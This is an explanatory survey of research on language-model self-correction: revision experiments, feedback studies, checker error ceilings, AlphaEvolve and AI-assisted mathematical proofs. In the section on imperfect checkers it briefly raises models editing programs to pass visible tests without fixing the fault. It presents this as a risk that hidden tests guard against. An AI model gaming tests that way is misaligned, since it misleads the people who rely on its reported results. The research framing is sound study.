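People often catch their own mistakes on a second reading, without any new information. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, tested whether models can do the same. People and models answered the same questions and then saw an earlier answer, which they could keep or change. The main experiments used five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The people were crowdworkers without special expertise.

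One task was to choose which of four explanations matched a given answer to a maths question. On average, people improved from 83.0% to 88.0%, while Claude 3.5 fell from 82.9% to 81.5%. DeepSeek-R1 improved the most of any model, from 94.8% to 95.3%.

Another task was to read film reviews and guess the rating, from 1 to 10, that each reviewer had given. All five models got worse when they revised their guesses, while people improved. Claude 3.5's mean squared error rose from 1.59 to 2.06. The three best annotators started with almost the same error, 1.60, and reduced it to 1.21, so people's greater room for improvement does not fully explain the difference.

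This study did include a resampling control. Each model answered again ten times without seeing its earlier answer and ten times with it. Seeing the earlier answer made little difference on the maths task, apart from a loss of 2 points for Claude 3.5. Tao and colleagues write that revision never significantly improved on answering afresh, but their results contain an exception on questions about the order of events, where Claude 3.5 scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% without.

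On the maths task, models changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect their errors. The difficulty was partly in finding a better answer. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o which of its answers were wrong, it fixed 33.4% of them, almost the same as the 33.3% expected from choosing randomly among the three remaining options. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3%, while two weaker models fixed only about 17%, apparently because they tended to keep their first choice.

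Tao and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of outside information, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the people had none either and still improved. As the coin and factoring examples in the previous section showed, more thought can help without new facts if the first attempt did not use everything available. Perhaps these models had little left to gain from a second look, or used it badly.

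The wording of the prompt also contributed to the losses. It described the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. A more neutral version, which told models to change a rating only if they found a specific error, reduced but did not eliminate the losses on film reviews. The human participants had no control in which they answered afresh, so some of their improvement might have come from doing the task twice.

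Two newer models did no better on the maths task. GPT-5-mini slipped from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

### Whether stronger models correct themselves better

The earlier calculation showed that self-critique can raise an accurate model's score only if it breaks very few correct answers. According to the Error Depth Hypothesis, accurate models may also make mistakes that are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* based its evidence for this on maths problems that three older models had answered wrongly. DeepSeek-Chat, which made the fewest mistakes, fixed 5 of 30 (17%), while GPT-3.5 fixed 45 of 168 (27%) and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 43 of 148 (29%).

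The samples were too small to show whether the models' fix rates differ. DeepSeek's rate was 17%, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. The paper suggests the rates differed because GPT-3.5 made mostly arithmetic errors, while DeepSeek more often misread the problem or reasoned badly. However, the models classified the errors themselves, and a model that cannot find its mistake may not label it correctly. The experiment used only wrong answers, so it did not measure how often the models changed correct answers to wrong ones.

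In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted changes for better and worse when 29 open models revised their answers. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. It also lowered accuracy in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from given correlations. Zhang also compared five prompts on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt lowered it least, and pressing models to switch answers lowered it more.

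Some of the gains in this study were very large. Llama-3.1-8B fixed 381 answers on GSM8K and broke 44, raising its accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%. But 17.4% is a suspiciously low first score, given that GPT-3.5 got about 76% on the same benchmark in 2023. Many of Llama's first answers may have been cut short or unreadable. If so, the gain is partly the format repair that Chen and colleagues describe. Zhang had complete paired records for only two of the GSM8K tests, and revision didn't raise accuracy in either. One model made no net change, and the other fixed 27 answers and broke 31.

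The newest models did better in *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, November 2026). In a task that resembles a decision in AI research, a model has to choose the fastest of four designs for part of a system that serves language models to users. It can use a simulator, but the researchers have planted a flaw in it. In half of the problems, the flaw makes the simulator recommend the wrong design. In the rest, it changes some predictions but the simulator still recommends the right one. The model then reviews its choice, without being told whether it was right, and names any limitation of the simulator that it thinks matters.

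Each model attempted 58 problems three times, making 174 choices. On review, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, raising its number right from 89 to 110. GPT-5.6 Terra also started with 89 right, but made 17 corrections and 15 new errors. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each made 14 corrections and only 1 new error, although both started with much higher scores.

Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement may have come from reading the simulator's code. The models could open the code at any time, but Sol looked at the flawed part before its first choice in only 4% of conversations. By the end of the review, it had done so in 80%. The review prompt also directed Sol to the simulator's limitations, much as the feedback prompt in Self-Refine spelled out a requirement that the first prompt had left vague.

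GPT-6 Astra had already read the flawed code before its first choice in every conversation, so its corrections look more like real reconsideration. All 14 came on problems where the simulator's recommendation was sound. Astra had found the flaw, wrongly abandoned the recommendation because of it, and then returned to the recommendation on review. It had only 21 wrong choices to fix, the fewest of any model in the study, and it fixed the highest share of them, which fits poorly with the Error Depth Hypothesis. But 21 is a small sample, and some of those choices are repeated attempts at the same problem. Hwang and colleagues also did not compare review with a fresh attempt using the same amount of computation, so the extra computation might also explain the corrections.

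### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the 2026 results are easier to compare when converted into fix and break rates. The first four rows come from Stav and colleagues and the last three from Hwang and colleagues.

| Model and task | Accuracy before and after | Share of wrong answers fixed | Share of right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, satisfiability | 34.6% to 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
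| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6% to 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% to 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% to 35.4% | 16% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simulator problems | 51.1% to 52.3% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulator problems | 51.1% to 63.2% | 36% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulator problems | 87.9% to 95.4% | 67% | 0.7% |

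Claude Haiku 4.5 had opposite results in two experiments. On satisfiability problems, it could test a solution condition by condition and leave it unchanged if it was correct. On BBEH, it often had no such test, and it changed more than a third of its correct answers to wrong ones. The ease of checking an answer therefore seems to matter at least as much as which model checks it.

The effect of self-critique also depends on first-attempt accuracy, which determines how many answers can be fixed or broken. GPT-4's break rate on GSM8K in 2023 was probably not much worse than Mistral Large's on satisfiability, but GPT-4 had very few wrong answers to fix, while nearly two-thirds of Mistral Large's first answers were wrong. GPT-6 Astra started with high accuracy and improved only because it broke so few correct answers.

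Different controls explain some of the remaining disagreement. Stav and colleagues compared revised answers with first drafts, while Tao and colleagues also compared them with fresh attempts. The comparison with first drafts is reasonable for someone deciding whether to add a review step to an existing system, but the comparison with fresh attempts is more relevant to recursive self-improvement. If resampling could match a gain for the same money, that gain is not evidence that the model has learned to find its own mistakes.

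No experiment so far combines the newest models with a baseline that uses the same amount of compute and a check for format repair. Huang and colleagues could fairly say that the models of 2023 could not correct their own reasoning, and they qualified the claim with "yet" in their title. It would be wrong to say the same of language models now. The evidence that models can correct their reasoning is strongest on tasks where they can check their work, and GPT-6 Astra introduced only one new error, which suggests that break rates can fall a long way.

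### How many rounds help

When self-critique helps, most of the benefit comes from the first revision. Tao and colleagues let GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revise up to five times on the maths task, and revisions after the first added almost nothing. Showing a model two independent answers of its own, or an answer from the other model, sometimes made the first improvement larger but didn't lead to continued gains. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's number of correct answers fell by another 5 in the second round, although GPT-4 Turbo recovered some of the correct answers it had lost in the first.

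*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* tested models only on questions they had already answered wrong. Over three rounds of checking and re-solving, GPT-3.5 fixed 68% of its wrong answers and Claude 3 Haiku 61%, while DeepSeek fixed 20% in the first round and no more after that. A user who doesn't know which answers are wrong would have to put the right ones through the same three rounds, and some of those would become wrong.

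Three rounds of review could still help a model that rarely changes a right answer to a wrong one. If each model's rates on the simulator problems stayed the same under repeated review, the formula in the previous section implies that accuracy would level off at about 99% for GPT-6 Astra and about 54% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Hwang and colleagues gave each model only one review, so their data can't show whether Astra would have fixed its remaining 8 wrong choices or started to change right ones.

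## Experiments in which the model receives outside feedback

A self-critique loop can fail because the model doesn't notice an error, or because it notices the error but can't correct it. Researchers can tell these failures apart by giving the model information about its errors and measuring how much its answers improve.

Reflexion, published by Noah Shinn and colleagues in 2023, was an early loop that used outside feedback. After each attempt, an evaluator judged the result. The model then wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong and tried again with that reflection in its context. For programming tasks, the evaluator could run unit tests, which check whether a program returns the expected output for particular inputs. The test results drove the gains in two ways. They ended the loop once a program passed, so the model couldn't go on to break it, and they gave the model something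 definite to reflect on. But Verma points out in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) that Reflexion's reported gains were over systems that made only one attempt. That comparison can't separate the value of the test results from the value of an extra attempt.

### Knowing what to fix

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including maths questions, law exam questions and humanities essays. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if the grader, GPT-4.1, finds that it meets all of them. Models had five turns, one to write a draft and four to revise it. In the unaided condition, they received no information about the checklist and could stop revising when they chose. In the guided condition, they received feedback after each turn on the criteria they had failed. The table gives the percentage of answers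 that passed at each turn.

| Model | Condition | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unaided | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| | Guided | 29.5 | 76.4 | 87.9 | 92.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | Unaided | 27.5 | 28.3 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| | Guided | 27.5 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Unaided | 18.7 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
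| | Guided | 18.7 | 81.7 | 94.3 | 97.2 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Unaided | 8.1 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| | Guided | 8.1 | 57.6 | 77.7 | 86.6 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Unaided | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| | Guided | 4.7 | 43.2 | 59.2 | 66.9 | 69.7 |

Unaided revision changed these scores by about two points at most, although Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law questions. One round of guidance more than doubled every score. GPT-5 started far ahead of DeepSeek-R1 but finished well behind it with guidance, so a model that writes better first answers isn't necessarily better at using feedback.

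Two of the models were also tested in an intermediate condition, in which they saw the whole checklist but had to work out which items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% by the fifth turn, compared with 31.3% unaided and 94.7% with full guidance, so most of its difficulty was not knowing what to fix. Llama 3.1 70B went from 4.6% unaided to 48.2% with the checklist and 69.7% with full guidance. It still failed 30% of the problems after being told its mistakes, so it had much more trouble than Gemini making corrections.

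However, not knowing what to fix isn't quite the same as failing to detect an error. A checklist gives the model the grader's criteria, which even a careful writer might not guess from the question. The vague first prompt in the Self-Refine experiment caused a similar problem. A fairer test of error detection would show the model the checklist before its first draft and then measure whether revision still helped. The guided scores may also partly measure obedience to the checklist. Experts judged 33 items inappropriate in a sample of 854, but a model has to satisfy such items too to pass.

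Strong models do much better at finding flaws that someone has planted in an answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes a test with 2,000 such answers. A large model fixed the planted flaw in 86.3% of cases without help and in 95.6% with a user's feedback. A small model fixed it in 42.7% of cases without help and in 77.9% with feedback. The large model had little trouble detecting these flaws, perhaps because it could recognise them without knowing a grader's private criteria.

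DeepSeek-R1 may also miss errors on RefineBench because it hardly looks for them. Its reasoning became about 70% shorter after the first turn, and phrases associated with checking and self-correction became much rarer. In one example, it reread its solution on the third turn, declared it logically consistent and made no substantive changes.

### When the model knows it is wrong

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tried to remove the detection problem. They tested three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of which used extended reasoning. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback on the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, all of the model's earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. It was not allowed to reveal the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it appeared in the feedback. The tested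 model then tried again, for up to ten rounds.

Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then much more slowly. As with Huang and colleagues' oracle, the loop stopped as soon as an answer was right, so accuracy would have approached 100% if the model had kept fixing the same share of its remaining errors each round. Jiang and colleagues compared the final scores with a target, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all of the feedback successfully. Even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the target on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, so the gap there amounts to a handful of problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they finished 3% to 8% below it.

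Detailed feedback did help. Llama 4 Maverick reached about 47% on AIME and 86% on GPQA when it was told only that its answers were wrong, and 73.3% and 96.5% when it was given GPT-4.1 mini's explanations. Some of this gain may have come from the worked solutions, because the feedback could include intermediate steps as long as it left out the final answer.

The 86% is surprisingly low, because GPQA questions have four options and simple elimination would find the right one by the fourth attempt. The models had their full history in context, but they often failed to use it and kept returning to the same one or two options.

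On other tasks, the cause of the errors is harder to identify. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the causes of the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds, and two human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. For the version with extended reasoning, o4-mini attributed all of the remaining AIME errors to "feedback resistance", meaning that the model had not followed clear and accurate advice. It gave the same label to 85.7% of the errors on GPQA and 62.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, where poor feedback explained most of the other errors. But a model that can't carry out a difficult step may get the same label as one that ignores advice. For example, no model got above 20% on a task that required multiplying five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16, which seems more like an inability to do the arithmetic than a refusal to follow advice.

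The answer key may also have been wrong in some cases. In one of the paper's examples of resistance, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. It answered wheat and kept that answer after being told it was wrong. Histories of the Green Revolution usually start with Norman Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico, so there was good reason to keep the answer.

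Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for the resistance. Putting the feedback into a conversational format made little difference. Resistance did not depend on how many reasoning steps a problem needed or how well known its subject was, and different models resisted feedback on different questions. Only confidence fitted the results. The researchers measured it by sampling 50 answers to each question and checking how much they varied. Feedback fixed almost none of the errors when the answers were nearly all the same, but 40% to 80% when they varied widely. However, a model whose answers vary is also more likely to reach the right one by chance in ten further attempts, so this doesn't prove that confidence makes a model resist advice.

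Forcing the models to vary their answers helped somewhat. Raising the temperature each round did little by itself. Accuracy improved when the researchers also drew 25 answers per round and discarded any that the model had already tried, but it still fell short of the target. Despite this shortfall, the models said yes more than 95% of the time when asked whether they understood the feedback and would update their beliefs.

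These results seem to conflict with RefineBench, where Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% with guidance. The models differ, and they also had to make different kinds of corrections. Feedback on an essay might point out a missing argument, which the model can simply add. Correcting a solution to a competition problem may require a new derivation, which the model doesn't get from knowing which step failed. On hard reasoning tasks, many failures therefore remain even after someone else has found the error.

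### Whether the failing test or the second try helps

Programming tasks make it easier to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of an extra attempt, because running tests takes little compute. Verma gave three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model, 378 short Python tasks. When a program failed, the model had up to eight more attempts under one of four conditions. In blind resampling, it saw only the original task. In the placebo condition, it also saw its failed program and was told that the program was incorrect. The third condition added the test output, and the fourth also asked the model to explain the failure before rewriting the program. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

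| Model size | First attempt | Blind resampling | Placebo | Test output | Test output and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Test output appears to raise the smallest model's score by 12.2 points compared with a single attempt, but lowers it by 6.1 points compared with blind resampling. Adding test output to the placebo made no statistically significant difference at any model size. Reflection scored highest for the largest model, but its 0.8-point lead over blind resampling was not significant either, and it used two and a half times as many tokens.

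All four conditions, including blind resampling, relied on outside feedback, because test results determined when to stop. The experiment therefore shows that these models gained a lot from a reliable way to recognise a correct program, and little or nothing from reading why the previous one had failed.

Verma attributes the penalty to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program produced a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Showing the models correct solutions to other tasks did no measurable harm, so the longer prompt alone probably didn't cause the penalty. The penalty also appeared in a second model family, DeepSeek-Coder, and was smaller for models with better first attempts. The reason may be that a better failed program is a better starting point for edits, but this pattern is based on only six configurations.

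*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) studied 290 harder cases, each pairing a model with a task it had failed in all eight earlier attempts. The study used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights and did not train them further. Each condition allowed four new attempts, and a program counted as a success only if it also passed tests whose contents never appeared in any prompt.

Blind resampling solved 26 of the 290 cases. Showing the models their failed code and telling them to correct it solved only 8. Adding up to six specific test failures brought the total back to 26. To check whether the content of those failures mattered, İşcan replaced them with the same number of generic bullet points, and the total dropped to 11. This is better evidence than Verma's that models can use the content of a failing test. But that content only made up for the harm done by showing the old code,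 so the models did no better than with blind resampling. The advantage over generic bullet points also reversed in a small separate sample, so it may not be reliable.

Both studies provide little evidence about today's best models, which are far larger and write much better first drafts. The penalty in Verma's experiment had nearly disappeared at 7 billion weights. Stronger models may well gain from test output, but showing this would require the same blind resampling control.

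### The ceiling that an imperfect checker sets

Blind resampling works only if a checker can recognise a right answer. Suppose a share *p* of a model's answers to a problem is right. The checker accepts every right answer, but also accepts a share *e* of the wrong ones. The model keeps generating answers until the checker accepts one.

On any draw, the chance of a right answer that the checker accepts is *p*, and the chance of a wrong answer that it accepts is (1 − *p*)*e*. The accepted answer is therefore right with probability

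*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*e*)

The number of draws doesn't appear in the formula, because rejecting one answer doesn't improve the next. More draws make it more likely that the checker will accept something, but the accepted answer is no more likely to be right.

| Share of answers that are right (*p*) | Accepted answer is right, *e* = 2% | Accepted answer is right, *e* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
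| 10% | 84.7% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 33.6% | 91.0% |
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 50.0% |

A checker that accepts only one in 50 wrong answers works well on easy problems. But when the model is right once in a thousand attempts, the same checker accepts about 20 wrong answers for every right one. For 95% of accepted answers to be correct on such a problem, the checker could accept no more than about one in 19,000 wrong answers.

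*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer after a limited number of draws. With *p* at 10% and *e* at 2%, that chance is about 61% after 10 draws and 84.6% after 50, which is almost at the ceiling, so further draws add very little.

Feedback that the model can use, by contrast, raises *p*. If a useful hint raised *p* from 0.1% to 1%, the ceiling would rise from about 5% to 34% with the same checker. But repair might also raise *e* if the model edits its program to pass the visible tests without fixing the fault. İşcan's hidden tests guarded against counting such programs as successes.

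Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first brought this ceiling to prominence in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, originally titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They used the original tests of two programming benchmarks as the checker, then used much larger test sets to see which accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers.

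Weaker models had a larger share of such false successes. For some of them, even unlimited resampling could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues also considered what happens when a wrong program does damage. If the damage was four times the value of a correct program, the best policy for all four models they examined was to stop after five attempts or fewer.

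False successes also become more common as the number of attempts grows, because easy problems leave the loop early and hard ones remain. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) treats a problem that needs *N* attempts as having an acceptance rate of 1/*N*. If *e* is 2%, about 18% of the accepted answers are wrong when a problem needs 10 attempts, and about 80% are wrong when it needs 40. Human experts who rechecked a sample of accepted answers found the same upward trend, while language models acting as judges underestimated the number of errors.

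The benefit of using a language model as the checker depends on which model does the checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and compared each solver's accuracy with the highest accuracy it could reach with different checkers. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in another model family. More accurate models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. This may be partly because newer models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a separate check to catch. Qwen3 used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

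Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 2% of wrong answers, independently, and always accept right ones. A majority vote would accept only about 0.12% of wrong answers, and for a problem with *p* at 0.1% the ceiling would rise from about 5% to 46%. If all three made the same mistakes, it would stay at about 5%. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote can even lower the ceiling, because a wrong answer that most judges accept will pass the vote almost every time, while a single judge might reject it. Voting lowered the ceiling on the maths problems but not on GPQA.

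Chen and colleagues rank checkers from formal verifiers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked checkers. The ceiling helps explain why. A sound proof checker has an *e* of practically zero, so even after millions of failed attempts, a proof it accepts can be trusted. Few decisions in building a better AI system have a checker like that, and a model probably rarely gets the most valuable ideas right. For those ideas, *p* is small, so even a low error rate in the checker matters a great deal.

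A system working on a new kind of problem may have to write its own checker, which can have the opposite fault of rejecting right answers. The formula assumes that right answers always pass, and Stroebl and colleagues thought it unclear whether a checker that rejects all of them would arise in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checkers written by language models, found many that do. In one batch of 222 checkers, between 68 and 75, depending on the test condition, rejected every answer, right or wrong. A loop with such a checker never accepts anything, which is at least easier to notice than accepting wrong answers.

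## Search systems that revise against an automatic checker

Search systems that pair a language model with a reliable automatic checker have beaten published mathematical results and improved parts of Google's computing infrastructure, usually without changing the model's weights.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that searches for better computer programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs each new program and scores the result.

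A typical task is circle packing, such as fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The starting program might lay the circles out in rows. AlphaEvolve puts this program from its database in a prompt, and one of Google's Gemini models proposes an edit, such as a rule that moves larger circles towards the corners. The evaluator runs the edited program, checks the circles for overlaps and adds up the radii. AlphaEvolve stores programs that score well in the database and draws on them for later prompts.

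Always choosing the highest-scoring program could leave the search stuck on an idea that can't be improved further, so the database also preserves variety. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the database can keep several separate populations, called islands, or consider features such as a program's length as well as its score. The system also uses two models, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one to make fewer, better suggestions.

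This is a self-critique loop in which an automatic checker, instead of the model, judges the model's work. A bad edit does no lasting harm because the better program is still in the database.

AlphaEvolve's forerunner was FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023. It also had a language model modify programs and kept the ones that scored well, but it evolved single functions, while AlphaEvolve can evolve whole codebases. FunSearch found new constructions for the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line.

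Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It set a record in 11 dimensions by finding an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes when applied twice.

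People did some of the work that made these searches succeed. Google DeepMind reports that most of its experiments took hours to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Savings in Google's own AI development

AlphaEvolve has also improved the systems that Google uses to build AI. One of its programs helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and by May 2025 it had been recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources for more than a year. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming Google AI chip.

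In the clearest published case of a search loop feeding back into AI development, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's edits, so the system had sped up the training of its own components.

The small saving also shows why one such gain doesn't lead to rapid growth. A 23% improvement to the kernel that saves only 1% of training time implies that the kernel took up about 4% to 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast kernel could have saved no more than that. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1%, and AlphaEvolve would have to find most of them in other parts of the process.

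Google DeepMind also says the system cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. That might matter more than the 1% saving, because it speeds up the search for further improvements. But the company did not report whether the faster training produced a Gemini model better at finding the next saving. It measured a first gain, *g*, but not the ratio between successive gains, *r*.

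Google has since extended this work. A daily.dev summary of a later company update lists new chip designs and a 9% reduction in the storage that software takes up. Anant Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, reports that AlphaEvolve became generally available to outside customers in July 2026. These are additional gains, but they don't show that each gain makes the next easier to find.

### The Jacobian counterexample

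Some striking results of 2026 came from general-purpose models working on problems whose answers others could check. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's Claude Fable model had found a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture.

The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, the map is reversible in a small region around every point. The conjecture was that such a map must also be reversible as a whole, so that no two inputs could give the same output. Fable's counterexample takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z*. Writing *u* for 1 + *xy*, its three outputs are:

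*u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). A page of algebra is enough to confirm this. For example, the last output for the second input is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Finding the map is harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao points out that about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant have to vanish, far more than the number of coefficients one can adjust in a map of this size. A brute-force search would therefore be very unlikely to find the map. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

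In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says that by the time he woke up the next morning, someone had verified the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed it with a different proof assistant in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

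Much less is public about the search. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, apart from the use of Fable. Without a record of the failed attempts, nobody can tell whether the model reached the answer by revising earlier attempts, trying a great many candidates, or identifying early on which structure to use.

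### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how groups of agents, all using an unreleased model, worked on different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite. In about 50 hours, another group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems and gave them this solution to build on. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most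 useful ideas from each group and share them in new prompts.

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. The Navier–Stokes work used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Simon Willison, a software developer, estimated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million.

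These figures show that the agents exchanged a great deal of intermediate work, but not how much of it was criticism or revision. OpenAI's account doesn't include how many attempted proofs the agents rejected or how often one agent found a mistake in another's argument. The weights also changed during the effort, when OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

The agents also had human research to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to make related equations break down by combining an infinite sequence of simpler flows. Their method required an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the remaining task was to make that force smooth. Credit for the result is in dispute. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan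 Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI says it acted on rumours and saw none of their work.

According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an internal Claude model proved that the six-dimensional sphere admits a complex structure, which settled an old question in geometry, and then translated the whole proof into Lean for automatic checking. A model that can do this can find out whether its proof is sound without waiting for a human referee. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one they wanted to prove.

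### How much the search procedure contributes

Results like these could come from a clever search procedure, a capable model, a well-chosen problem or a large budget. Several studies from 2026 vary the search procedure while keeping the model fixed or nearly so.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. The first, independent sampling, generates many separate programs with a model and keeps the best. The second also shows the model earlier programs that ran successfully, chosen at random regardless of score. Each method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem. The table shows five of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

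| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sampling with earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
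| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling with earlier programs did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so its scores could be low by chance. AlphaEvolve did far better on the touching-spheres problem, but it probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance, so its search procedure may not be the reason.

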